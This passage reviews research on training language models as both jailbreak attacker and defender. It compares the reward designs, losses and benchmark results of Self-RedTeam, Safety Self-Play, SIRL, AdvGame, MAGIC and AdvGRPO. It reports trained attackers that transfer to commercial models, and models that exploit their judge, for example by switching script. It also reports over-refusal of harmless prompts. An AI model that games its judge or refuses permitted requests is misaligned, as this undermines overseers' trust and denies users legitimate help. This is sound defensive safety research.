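1. The model receives a seed request and an instruction to play the attacker. It has to disguise a harmful seed without losing its harmful purpose, or make a benign seed look suspicious while keeping it innocent.
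2. It reasons in a private passage and then writes the finished prompt. Only the prompt goes to the defender.
3. The same model, now with the defender's instruction, reads the prompt, reasons privately and answers.
4. WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters, supplies three labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The private reasoning plays no part in the scoring.

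The labels determine the zero-sum harm and refusal terms. Both roles also have a format term, and the attacker has a faithfulness term that depends on keeping the seed's label. Each term adds a fixed amount if its condition holds and subtracts the same amount otherwise.

Liu and colleagues give the sizes of these rewards only as symbols. The table below sets each size to one point for illustration and covers only cases where both roles get the format right. The terms appear in the order harm, refusal, format and, for the attacker, faithfulness.

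| Seed | Judge's label for the rewrite | Response | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 −1 +1 = −1 | +1 +1 +1 +1 = 4 |
| Harmful | Harmful | Refusal | +1 +1 +1 = 3 | −1 −1 +1 +1 = 0 |
| Benign | Benign | Refusal | +1 −1 +1 = 1 | −1 +1 +1 +1 = 2 |
| Benign | Benign | Helpful answer | +1 +1 +1 = 3 | −1 −1 +1 +1 = 0 |
| Harmful | Benign | Helpful answer | +1 +1 +1 = 3 | −1 −1 +1 −1 = −2 |

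In the third row, the attacker is rewarded when the defender refuses a harmless prompt. This encourages the attacker to look for such prompts, which the defender then learns to answer. In the last row, the attacker has rewritten a harmful request so mildly that it is no longer harmful, and the faithfulness term makes this the attacker's worst result.

### Turning two sets of rewards into one update

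The learning algorithm is REINFORCE++, a relative of PPO that does without PPO's extra network for predicting rewards. Let $A_P$ be the reward of role $P$, attacker or defender, minus the KL penalty. The training signal is

$$A_P^{\text{norm}}=\frac{A_P-\text{mean}(A_P)}{\text{std}(A_P)},$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over that role's outputs alone. A positive signal makes the text more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

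A small example shows why it matters to normalise each role separately. Suppose both prompts in a batch are harmful, and the defender answers one harmfully and the other harmlessly but without refusing. With the one-point rewards and no KL penalty, the defender scores −1 and 1, and the attacker scores 4 and 2. The mean of all four scores is 1.5, so a shared mean would reinforce both attacks and discourage both answers, including the harmless one. With separate means, the harmless answer and the successful attack each get a signal of +1, while the harmful answer and the failed attack each get −1.

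Reinforcement learning on these rewards alone made the model worse at ordinary conversation. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers to everyday instructions with those of GPT-4o, the win rate of Qwen2.5 14B fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues added a supervised loss on 30,000 examples. For each example, the original model answered a harmless prompt and then, in a fresh session, wrote out reasoning that could have led to the answer. Training on these examples alongside the game brought the win rate to 38.1%.

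The recovery was incomplete on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys precise instructions such as length limits. Qwen2.5 14B met all the instructions in 80.4% of prompts before training, 69.1% after self-play alone, and 74.3% when the supervised loss was added. Accuracy on MMLU barely changed. The supervised loss also reduced robustness, raising the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 27.2% to 37.2%.

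### Results on five models

Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models, Llama 3.1 8B, and an "abliterated" copy of Llama 3.1, whose tendency to refuse had been deliberately removed. The table shows attack success rates before and after training with the supervised loss. The plain harmful requests come from WildGuardTest. The last column gives the share of harmless jailbreak-style prompts from WildJailbreak that each model answered.

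| Model | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench jailbreaks | Plain harmful requests | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 51.7% → 33.0% | 26.5% → 17.8% | 2.2% → 0.5% | 99.2% → 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 39.0% → 22.2% | 27.8% → 16.1% | 2.7% → 0.2% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 21.7% → 10.6% | 13.1% → 6.4% | 2.2% → 0% | 99.2% → 96.9% |
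| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 54.0% → 23.9% | 25.9% → 14.4% | 6.3% → 0.3% | 98.4% → 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 99.1% → 24.0% | 93.7% → 39.6% | 65.4% → 22.1% | 55.3% → 1.9% | 99.2% → 80.6% |

All of these are fixed tests. The HarmBench jailbreaks, for example, are ready-made attacks, most of them originally aimed at older models.

The paper's abstract says that Self-RedTeam improves the safety of RLHF-trained models "by up to 95%". The matching figure is for plain harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, where the attack success rate fell from an already low 6.3% to 0.3%. That is a 95% relative reduction but only six percentage points. The requests contained no jailbreak, so the figure is not evidence of resistance to attack.

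Across nine safety measures, the average relative improvement was 33% for Qwen2.5 3B, 40% for Qwen2.5 7B, and 45% for both Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. If anything, these averages understate the effect, because three of the measures are rates of safe behaviour that started at 86% or higher and had little room to rise. The other six are attack success rates, which fell by an average of 48% to 66%, depending on the model. But WildJailbreak prompts still succeeded between a fifth and half of the time after training, so none of these models was close to secure.

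Liu and colleagues also tested circuit breakers, a defence that alters a model's internal representations of harmful text, and describe its gains as limited. It had almost no effect on Qwen2.5 7B, but on Llama 3.1 8B it beat a separate run of Self-RedTeam on DAN (5.0% against 21.3%), HarmBench (10.5% against 13.8%) and AlpacaEval 2. Self-RedTeam did better on WildJailbreak (19.2% against 31.2%). Self-RedTeam's clearer advantage is that the same settings worked on both model families.

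### How much of the gain comes from co-training

Any extra safety training might have produced some of these gains. To isolate the attacker's contribution, Liu and colleagues trained comparison models on fixed prompts, keeping the defender's rewards and the supervised loss the same. The table lists the fixed-prompt results first and the self-play results second.

| Model | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench jailbreaks | Harmless prompts answered |
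|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 65.5% / 53.9% | 32.8% / 33.0% | 19.3% / 17.8% | 98.5% / 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.6% / 48.9% | 21.4% / 22.2% | 15.9% / 16.1% | 99.2% / 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.5% / 37.2% | 10.4% / 10.6% | 8.4% / 6.4% | 98.8% / 96.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% / 21.4% | 23.0% / 23.9% | 13.7% / 14.4% | 94.1% / 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 43.2% / 24.0% | 45.2% / 39.6% | 26.0% / 22.1% | 89.4% / 80.6% |

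Self-play did better on WildJailbreak for every model. On DAN it made no real difference except on the abliterated model, and on HarmBench the results were mixed. The seed prompts also came from WildJailbreak, although the test used a different part of the dataset. The benefit of co-training is therefore clearest on the test most like the training data, and this comparison gives little reason to expect the same benefit elsewhere. The abliterated model improved most, but it also refused many more harmless prompts, so part of its gain may come from a greater tendency to refuse any prompt.

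Small differences in the table could easily be noise. For the abliterated model, Liu and colleagues report a WildJailbreak figure of 24.0%, plus or minus 8.1 points, averaged over eight checkpoints.

Co-training looks considerably better without the supervised loss. On Qwen2.5 14B, using self-play instead of fixed prompts lowered the attack success rate from 51.4% to 27.2% on WildJailbreak, from 12.2% to 4.0% on DAN, and from 8.3% to 4.6% on HarmBench. The supervised loss seems to undo much of the benefit of training against the attacker on that model. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, DAN attacks succeeded more often after self-play (24.6%) than after training on fixed prompts (19.7%), even without the supervised loss.

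A more basic problem is the choice of fixed prompts. Liu and colleagues call them static attacks, but their description of the data suggests that they were the same plain requests used as seeds. If so, the comparison models were not trained on any jailbreaks, and their poor results on jailbreaks are unsurprising. The fixed-prompt defender also quickly became almost perfectly harmless on its training prompts, as one would expect if they were easy. If the fixed prompts were plain requests, the experiment shows that training on rewritten prompts helps, but not that the attacker has to keep learning. A better control would use rewrites from a frozen copy of the original attacker, or the jailbreaks already in WildJailbreak.

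Self-play adds a modest amount of run time. On Llama 3.1 8B, a run took 2 hours 43 minutes with self-play and 1 hour 51 minutes with fixed prompts. With the supervised loss, each took about three and a half hours.

### What the attacker learned

There is better evidence that a changing defender keeps the attacker from repeating itself. Liu and colleagues trained another attacker against a frozen defender and had GPT-4o sort about 250 prompts from each attacker into 35 known jailbreak tactics. Against the frozen defender, 86% of the prompts used the same tactic, embedding the request in a detailed context. In self-play, the most common tactic accounted for 30% of the prompts.

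The entropy $H$ of such a distribution, in bits, summarises how varied the tactics are, and $2^H$ is the number of equally common tactics that would have the same entropy. $2^H$ was 4.6 for the self-play attacker and 1.9 for the attacker with the frozen defender. The second attacker also drifted from its task, and only about 60% of its rewrites kept the seed's harmful or benign label.

By a second measure, based on the similarity of sentence embeddings, self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse than attacks against a frozen defender, but only about 4% more diverse than the untrained model's attacks. Self-play therefore seems mainly to prevent a loss of variety. GPO needed an explicit diversity reward to do this.

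The evidence that the attacks were new is weaker. It rests on perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text a low probability. The original model's perplexity was 24.7 on attacks from self-play and 8.6 on a comparison set. But Liu and colleagues say in one place that the comparison set came from the attacker with the frozen defender, and in another that it came from the untrained model. Odd phrasing can also raise perplexity, even when the tactic is not new.

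The role of private reasoning is less clear than the paper suggests. Liu and colleagues report that attacks were least diverse when the model had to write them without reasoning first. Yet on Qwen2.5 14B, self-play without either private reasoning or the supervised loss gave lower attack success rates than the full method on WildJailbreak, DAN and HarmBench, with almost the same AlpacaEval score. The model trained this way answered 94.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 96.9% for the full method.

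On Llama 3.1 8B, private reasoning mattered much more. Without it, WildJailbreak attacks almost never succeeded, but the model answered only 53% of the harmless prompts written in jailbreak style. Private reasoning raised this to 85%, and the supervised loss brought it to 94%.

Llama also had trouble as the attacker, refusing 25% of requests to rewrite a prompt over several checkpoints. The abliterated version refused 7%, and the Qwen models refused at most about 0.1%. Liu and colleagues think the original model's safety training carries over into the attacker role through the shared weights. This is direct evidence that the two roles can interfere, as critics of shared gradients predicted, although the defender still improved on most tests.

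### A different judge and attacks that adapt

WildGuard supplied both the training rewards and many of the test results, so the defender might have learned to exploit its mistakes. To check this, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B again with Qwen3Guard, a newer classifier from different developers, and still tested it with WildGuard. If the original gains had come from exploiting WildGuard, the new model should have done worse. Instead, its attack success rate fell from 48.9% to 44.1% on WildJailbreak and from 16.1% to 14.2% on HarmBench. This is good evidence that the gains did not come from exploiting mistakes specific to WildGuard, though the two classifiers could make some of the same mistakes.

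Liu and colleagues also argue that benchmarks such as XSTest and DAN do not depend on a judge because they come with their own labels. But those labels describe the prompts, and a classifier or some other rule still has to decide whether the response was harmful or a refusal.

Three attacks that adapt to the target are a harder test. PAIR and AutoDAN used the HarmBench classifier as their judge, and X-Teaming used GPT-4o.

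| Model | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% | 88% → 62% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% | 88% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% | 76% → 66% |

Self-RedTeam reduced PAIR's success by 39% to 51%, even though the defender had not trained against PAIR. It helped much less against the multi-turn attacks of X-Teaming. That test covered only 50 behaviours, with ten attack plans for each, so the improvement on the 7B model probably means that 40 attacks succeeded instead of 44. Training used single prompts and single answers, which may explain why so little of the protection carried over to conversations.

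### Safety Self-Play and the replay of past failures

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also has one model play attacker and defender, but its method, Safety Self-Play, starts from 5,000 harmful goals and no benign seeds. It keeps a memory of past failures to guard against forgetting.

A language model judges each response on a scale from 1, for a refusal or a safe redirection, to 5, for full compliance with the harmful goal. With score $S$, the rewards are

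$$r^{\text{att}}=\frac{S-1}{4},\qquad r^{\text{def}}=\frac{5-S}{4}.$$

A score of 2, for example, gives the attacker 0.25 and the defender 0.75. Unlike Self-RedTeam's three labels, the scale distinguishes a partial failure from a complete one. But these rewards don't favour answering harmless requests, so the model avoids over-refusal only to the extent that training on harmful goals doesn't teach it to refuse harmless requests too.

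If either role earns less than 0.5, the case goes into a pool of failures. The attacker's pool stores goals for which it could not write a successful attack, and the defender's pool stores prompts that got past it. Later batches include some of these cases, which the method selects by an upper confidence bound, a rule that balances difficult cases against neglected ones:

$$\text{priority}_i=(1-\bar r_i)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}}.$$

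Here $\bar r_i$ is the latest reward on case $i$, $n_i$ is the number of times training has replayed it, $N$ is the size of the pool, and $c=\sqrt2$. After each replay, the method updates the reward and removes the case if the reward has reached 0.5.

Each pool settled at about 80 cases. With $N=80$, a prompt that drew full compliance and has been replayed once gets a priority of 3.09, while a prompt that drew a score of 4 and has never been replayed gets 3.71. The rule therefore mostly picks the least-replayed cases first, and the severity of a failure matters only after a few replays. The threshold also keeps responses with a score of 3 out of the pool, because they give both roles exactly 0.5, although Wang and colleagues count them as successful attacks in their tests.

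The table gives attack success rates on two of the four models tested. CAT is the embedding-based method of Xhonneux and colleagues, and ACE-Safety is another method that trains attacker and defender together.

| Defence | Qwen2.5 7B: GCG | PAIR | DAN | Mistral3 8B: GCG | PAIR | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2% | 80.4% | 92.4% | 84.3% | 75.7% | 89.2% |
| CAT | 26.2% | 31.4% | 14.8% | 22.5% | 28.1% | 13.4% |
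| MART | 26.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% | 25.3% | 11.4% | 8.8% |
| ACE-Safety | 2.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% | 8.1% | 9.1% | 7.4% |
| Safety Self-Play | 1.7% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 8.5% | 6.5% | 2.8% |

Safety Self-Play did far better than MART and CAT, but its lead over ACE-Safety was small, and it did slightly worse than ACE-Safety on some attacks. Wang and colleagues describe their work as the first to apply self-play to language model safety, but Self-RedTeam had appeared months earlier, and they did not test against it.

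General ability fell more than in Self-RedTeam. Qwen2.5 7B fell from 79.5% to 72.6% on MMLU and from 84.8% to 78.0% on HumanEval, a programming test. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 84.5% to 75.3%. On OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal, the trained models refused about 25% of safe prompts. Models using four other defences refused more, but Wang and colleagues give no figure for the original models, so the effect of the training on over-refusal is unknown.

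### Does replay help, and do shared weights hurt?

Wang and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. The table averages their attack success rates over six kinds of attack.

| Version | Qwen2.5 7B | Vicuna 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.0% | 6.5% | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| Random choice of replayed cases | 4.2% | 8.4% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| No replay | 5.1% | 9.4% | 4.6% | 6.5% |
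| Separate attacker and defender | 6.2% | 11.3% | 5.9% | 8.0% |

Replay helped on all four models, by one to three percentage points. The selection rule mattered less on Mistral3, where random selection gave slightly better results for GCG, PAIR and TAP. These numbers may contain errors, because the full method's result for one attack on Vicuna is 5.1% in the main results and 10.1% in this comparison.

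Splitting the roles between two models worsened results the most, contrary to the shared-gradient argument. Attacker and defender may benefit from the same knowledge of what makes a prompt deceptive. But the paper gives few details of the two-model version, which may have done worse because it was tuned less carefully. La Malfa and colleagues found an advantage for separate weights in a 3-billion-parameter model, so the evidence on which design is better is mixed.

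Wang and colleagues also claim that replay lets both roles improve together. The two reward curves mirrored each other around 0.5 without replay, but both tended to rise when it was added. The two rewards in any one exchange add up to 1, so both averages can rise only if they come from different exchanges, such as replayed goals for the attacker and replayed prompts for the defender. Rising reward curves therefore don't by themselves show that both roles became stronger against each other.

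The attacker became effective against other models. Prompts from the trained Qwen2.5 7B succeeded on 59% of HarmBench behaviours against GPT-4o and 31.5% against Claude 3.5, about the same as Jailbreak-R1, a dedicated attack model. Those targets are long out of date, but the result illustrates Paulus and colleagues' objection to shared weights, which is that anyone who obtains the defender's weights also obtains a capable attacker. For Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues suggest instructing the released model to refuse requests that match the attacker's template, adding a separate safety classifier, and restricting access to the weights.

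### Safety training without an attacker

In *SAFETY INSTINCTS*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report that Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning (SIRL) gives models strong resistance to attack without using an attacker or an outside judge. They observed that models with safety training tend to be more certain of their words, as measured by lower entropy, when they refuse than when they give harmful answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, average entropy per token was 0.48 for safe responses and 1.16 for harmful ones.

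SIRL uses this certainty as the reward. For a prompt $q$ and a response $o$ of $T$ tokens,

$$r(q,o)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(o_t\mid q,o_{<t}),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token. The model writes four responses to each prompt, and training reinforces those with above-average reward. If two of them are refusals and two are harmful answers, with the average entropies above, the refusals get a normalised signal of +1 and the harmful answers −1.

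This depends on the model already tending to refuse harmful requests. If all four responses are harmful, SIRL still reinforces the most confident of them. SIRL would probably fail on a model like the abliterated Llama, whereas Self-RedTeam could restore that model's refusals because it had an outside judge. The prompts need no labels, but they come from a dataset built for safety training, so someone has already selected requests that a model should probably refuse.

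Shen and colleagues trained two Llama and two Qwen2.5 models on about 15,000 prompts. They report the share of attacks that fail, which we subtract from 100% to get the success rates here. The average success rate of 20 ready-made attacks fell from 15.7% to 0.9% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 17.2% to 0.1% on Qwen2.5 7B. With DPO, the rates were 1.8% and 4.0%, respectively.

Adaptive attacks succeeded more often, mostly against Qwen. GCG never succeeded on the Llama models and succeeded 3% to 6% of the time on Qwen. PAIR succeeded up to 11% of the time across the four models. RandomSearch, which makes random changes to a prompt and keeps those that help, never succeeded on Llama but succeeded 11% to 29% of the time on Qwen. The 29% result contradicts the paper's claim of at least 89% defence across fixed prompts and adaptive attacks.

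Certainty seems to be responsible for the improvement. When Shen and colleagues rewarded uncertainty instead, attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 27.9% of the time, nearly twice as often as before training. Random rewards had almost no effect. But pushing the model further towards certainty made it refuse harmless questions, so they stopped training after 30 steps.

These results can't be used to rank SIRL against the self-play methods. All three papers report results for Qwen2.5 7B, but those results differ widely even before any extra training.

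| Method | Attack on Qwen2.5 7B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | PAIR | 30.5% | 18.5% |
| Safety Self-Play | PAIR | 80.4% | 2.4% |
| Self-RedTeam | DAN | 39.0% | 22.2% |
| Safety Self-Play | DAN | 92.4% | 1.3% |
| SIRL | Average of 20 ready-made attacks | 17.2% | 0.1% |

Safety Self-Play and SIRL report success rates that differ by more than a factor of two for the same attack on the same original model. The papers used different harmful requests and different criteria for success. Safety Self-Play counts a score of 3 out of 5 as a successful attack. SIRL's language-model judges count any score below 5 out of 10 as a successful defence, and one of its other checks treats a response that opens with a stock phrase, even "Hello!", as a refusal. SIRL also took its ready-made attacks from prompts written to target Llama 3.1 8B, so they may work less well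 on Qwen.

The papers also differ in how they checked for over-refusal. Liu and colleagues compared their models before and after training on two sets of harmless prompts, while Wang and colleagues measured refusals only after training. Shen and colleagues tested SIRL on mathematics, programming and general conversation. These tests contain few requests that look harmful, so SIRL's low attack rates may depend more on extra refusals than its scores suggest.

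## Experiments where attacker and defender are separate models

Self-RedTeam and Safety Self-Play train a single set of weights to both attack and defend. Using separate weights takes more memory but lets developers release the defender without releasing a capable attacker. Four methods from late 2025 and 2026 separate the roles: AdvGame, MAGIC, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play and AdvGRPO. Experiments with these methods also provide evidence on how the judge should score responses and whether the attacker needs to keep learning.

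### How AdvGame works

Paulus and colleagues, at Meta, first released AdvGame in December 2025. It updates both models at every training step. The seeds are plain harmful and harmless requests from WildJailbreak, and each one goes through five stages:

1. The attacker rewrites the seed twice.
2. A judge checks whether each rewrite is faithful, meaning that it keeps the seed's intent.
3. The defender, which sees only the rewrite, writes two responses to each faithful one.
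4. The judge picks the better response in each pair. For a harmful seed this is the better deflection, and for a harmless seed it is the more compliant answer.
5. The judge compares the winning response to one rewrite with the winning response to the other, by the opposite standard, and so decides which rewrite was the better attack.

A faithful rewrite automatically beats an unfaithful one, and if both are unfaithful, the method skips the seed. Each seed therefore gives the defender at most two pairs of responses to learn from, and the attacker at most one pair of prompts. The last stage uses winning responses, so the attacker trains against a slightly better defender than the current one. This produced a slightly better final defender than using ordinary responses did.

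One language model does all the judging, with different instructions for each task. For deflection, it is instructed to give a flat refusal 3 to 5 out of 10, and a response that steers the user towards safe, related information 8 to 10. The defender therefore learns to redirect users more than to refuse them.

Paulus and colleagues argue against a zero-sum version of AdvGame, in which the last stage would reverse the defender's result, because the attacker could win by provoking gibberish. They give no results for that version to support the argument.

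Both models learn from their pairs through the DPO loss. Write $h_\pi$ for how far training has raised the log-probability of a defender's response above its starting value, and $h_\rho$ for the same measure of the attacker's prompt $x$, given a seed $s$ with label $c$. With $w$ for the winner of a pair and $l$ for the loser, the losses are

$$L_{\mathrm{def}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\pi(y_w\mid x)-h_\pi(y_l\mid x)]\big),$$

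$$L_{\mathrm{att}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\rho(x_w\mid c,s)-h_\rho(x_l\mid c,s)]\big).$$

Here the models generate new preference pairs at every step instead of drawing them from a fixed dataset, as ordinary DPO does. The defender's training prompts therefore change as the attacker changes.

The attacker's loss only approximates the objective of the game. A prompt's value to the attacker is its average reward over all the responses the defender might give, but the judge sees only one response per prompt. Suppose prompt A is 4 points better than prompt B half the time and 1 point worse the other half. On average A is 1.5 points better, and under the Bradley-Terry model a constant lead of 1.5 points would win 82% of comparisons. But A wins 98% of comparisons in the first case and 27% in the second, or about 63% overall. The loss therefore favours prompts that succeed often over prompts that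 occasionally succeed by a lot, which is probably fine for an attacker.

The models that generate the training text are not the latest versions. Their weights are running averages:

$$\bar\theta_{t+1}=\gamma\,\bar\theta_t+(1-\gamma)\,\theta_t,$$

where $\theta_t$ are the current weights and $\gamma=0.95$, so the average reaches back over roughly the last 20 steps. (The paper prints $\gamma$ and $1-\gamma$ the other way round, which would give almost no averaging, but it also calls $\gamma$ the decay rate, which normally means the weight on the old average.) DPO can learn from text that a different model wrote, so the mismatch does no harm. When training ends, the averaged models are the ones to keep.

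### AdvGame's results

The table shows rates before and after training. PAIR, TAP and GCG attacked each model directly, while the first four rows are fixed tests.

| Measure | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench jailbreaks | 31.6% → 4.7% | 25.0% → 7.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% → 8.5% | 58.6% → 6.4% |
| DAN | 36.3% → 10.3% | 49.3% → 42.0% |
| WildGuardTest jailbreaks | 38.6% → 1.2% | 29.7% → 2.1% |
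| PAIR | 45.0% → 7.2% | 42.5% → 9.1% |
| TAP | 48.8% → 10.0% | 49.0% → 12.8% |
| GCG | 61.6% → 25.3% | 42.8% → 24.4% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | 100% → 94.4% | 98.8% → 69.9% |
| Safe XSTest prompts answered | 82.4% → 81.2% | 84.4% → 88.0% |

For the fixed tests, Paulus and colleagues changed the standard evaluation software so that GPT-4o judged whether a response was harmful, not whether it was a refusal. A check for refusals might count a response as a successful attack when the defender had harmlessly redirected the person.

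The results for PAIR and TAP are the most impressive, since both attacks adapt to the target and neither was used in training. GCG, which produces gibberish text of a kind AdvGame does not train against, still succeeded about a quarter of the time.

The models mostly maintained their performance on ordinary tasks. Accuracy on MMLU barely changed, and scores on Arena-Hard, where a language model judges answers to difficult requests, rose from 55.5% to 61.3% for Qwen and from 33.6% to 41.0% for Llama. The main exception was Qwen's score on the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, which fell from 68.1% to 64.5%.

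After training, Llama refused about 30% of harmless prompts written in jailbreak style, and DAN templates still worked 42% of the time. It had evidently not learned to refuse everything that looks like a jailbreak, or the DAN templates would have failed. With three other defences, tested on the closely related Llama 3 8B, DAN templates worked at most 1% of the time, but the defended models all answered fewer of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts.

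Paulus and colleagues blame the over-refusal on the attacker. The ordinary Llama model refuses to write attacks, so they used an abliterated copy, and they think this copy produced too narrow a range of harmless prompts that look suspicious. XSTest would not reveal this problem, because it tests responses to alarming words rather than to jailbreak structure. The explanation is plausible but untested. Adding ready-made harmless prompts in jailbreak style might solve the problem, but Paulus and colleagues left them out to study the game on its own.

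The trained attacker is also useful on its own. Given ten attempts per behaviour, it succeeded against the original Qwen model on 55.6% of HarmBench behaviours, more than PAIR or TAP and slightly less than GCG. It writes the ten prompts directly, without any search.

### Comparing responses or scoring them one at a time

Paulus and colleagues chose pairwise judging because harm has no objective scale, so a judge may score inconsistently from one response to the next. Their pairwise judge still gives each response a score out of 10, but it sees both responses while scoring. In the single-response version, the judge scores each response separately, and the response with the higher score wins.

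They also tried replacing DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that several of the other experiments use. For each input, the model writes a group of outputs. Each output's training signal is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The results for Qwen2.5 7B were as follows.

| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard score |
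|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3% |
| Single-response scoring | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3% |
| No averaged weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6% |
| GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% | 51.5% |

Single-response scoring made every test result worse, even though both players earned higher rewards during training. Those rewards came from the single-response judge itself. This pattern would be expected if the models had learned to exploit the judge. Replacing the 32-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one also raised the rewards, and Paulus and colleagues suspect that the models were exploiting the judge there too.

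Dropping the averaged weights did even more damage. Averaging affects both the training text and the final weights, so we can't tell from this experiment which matters more. The benefit depends on the learning algorithm. With GRPO, generating text from averaged weights raised the attack success rate from 14.9% to 33.6% on HarmBench and from 31.7% to 63.7% on DAN, probably because GRPO is designed to learn from the current model's own outputs.

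The GRPO row is a poor test of GRPO itself, because this version also used single-response scoring and no averaged weights. Overall, its attack success rates are about as good as those of DPO with single-response scoring. GRPO's results were very different on Llama 3.1 8B. Attacks on that model succeeded less than 2% of the time on HarmBench, WildJailbreak and DAN, but it answered only 45.6% of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts.

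*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that single-response scoring can work. In its method, AdvGRPO, GPT-4.1 rates each response on several criteria and multiplies the ratings, so a response counts as a successful attack only if it is on topic and either harmful or detailed. After training, jailbreaks on HarmBench succeeded 4.7% of the time, the same as for AdvGame. Comparing responses may therefore be less necessary with a strong judge and a careful rubric, and Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that better reward models could close some of the gap.

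The two groups also disagree about whether GRPO is stable enough for co-training. Paulus and colleagues saw rewards fluctuate widely, while Bullwinkel and colleagues report stable training in every run. The AdvGRPO runs differ from those of Paulus and colleagues in the judge, the reward design, the number of trainable weights and the timing of updates. AdvGRPO remained stable when three of its features were removed one at a time, so none of the three alone can explain the difference in stability.

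### Giving the attacker a head start

Under GRPO, the defender learns nothing from an attack if all its responses earn the same reward. This happens often when the attacker is weak, because the defender resists every time. Many assistants are weak attackers because they refuse the task, and removing the refusals isn't enough to make them strong. When Bullwinkel and colleagues used Qwen2.5 14B to attack GPT-4.1 with single prompts, the ordinary model succeeded on 33% of HarmBench behaviours and an uncensored version on 25.5%. Training the ordinary model to attack raised its success rate to 79.5%.

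Wen and colleagues first trained the attacker in their method, MAGIC, with supervised learning. They took 8,800 rewrites of 440 harmful requests, covering 20 strategies such as role-play and persuasion, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write reasoning that could have led to each rewrite. They added 20,000 examples of harmless requests rewritten to look suspicious. The attacker and defender then trained against each other with GRPO, taking turns.

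MAGIC uses the classifier Qwen3Guard as its judge. The defender earns one reward for a safe response and another for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker receives the negative of the defender's total, plus a reward for using the right format. Unlike Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, MAGIC has no reward for keeping the seed's meaning, and it uses the seed's label instead of the rewrite to decide whether the defender should have refused. The table shows what happens when a rewrite changes the meaning, with each reward set to one point.

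| Seed | Rewrite | Response | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmless | Helpful answer | +1 −1 = 0 |
| Harmful | Harmless | Refusal | +1 +1 = 2 |
| Harmless | Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 +1 = 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful | Refusal | +1 −1 = 0 |

In the first two rows, the defender learns to refuse a harmless prompt, and in the last two, it has no incentive to refuse a harmful one. The attacker can also gain from such rewrites. It gets −2 before the format reward when the defender handles a faithful rewrite correctly, but it is guaranteed 0 if it turns a harmless seed into a harmful request. The supervised start and the KL penalty discourage this but don't rule it out.

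AdvGRPO gives the attacker a head start by first training it with reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. The attacker and defender then take turns training, switching every ten steps. One of the attacker's rewards measures the harm in the target's response, and another measures whether the prompt is coherent, follows the chosen strategy and keeps to the original goal.

Simply adding these two rewards can let quality outweigh harm, which matters more. Suppose one prompt scores 0.1 for harm and 0.3 for quality, while another scores 0 and 0.9. The second has the higher total despite scoring zero for harm. AdvGRPO normalises each reward separately before adding them, so the two prompts tie, and weighting harm slightly more would put the first ahead.

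Bullwinkel and colleagues also had to block some shortcuts. Attackers sometimes answered the harmful request instead of writing a prompt, so attacker outputs with headings, code blocks or numbered lists score zero. A defender that switches from English to another script also scores zero, because the switch might fool the judge.

AdvGRPO's attacker rewrites only harmful requests. The defender sees harmless requests in their plain form, so it could partly rely on a crude rule that elaborate prompts are harmful.

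### What MAGIC and AdvGRPO achieved

The AdvGRPO column below is for a defender that trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker.

| Measure | MAGIC, Qwen2.5 7B | MAGIC, Llama 3.1 8B | AdvGRPO, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 36.3% → 5.5% | 21.3% → 1.7% | 18.8% → 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 70.1% → 19.8% | 65.9% → 14.7% | 85.9% → 21.2% |
| DAN | 32.7% → 4.3% | 51.7% → 5.0% | 39.3% → 24.0% |
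| WildGuardTest | 36.5% → 2.3% | 18.7% → 1.2% | 23.7% → 1.7% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | 99.2% → 96.8% | 99.2% → 96.8% | 99.2% → 88.8% |
| Safe XSTest prompts answered | 94.0% → 94.5% | 90.8% → 93.2% | 95.6% → 93.6% |

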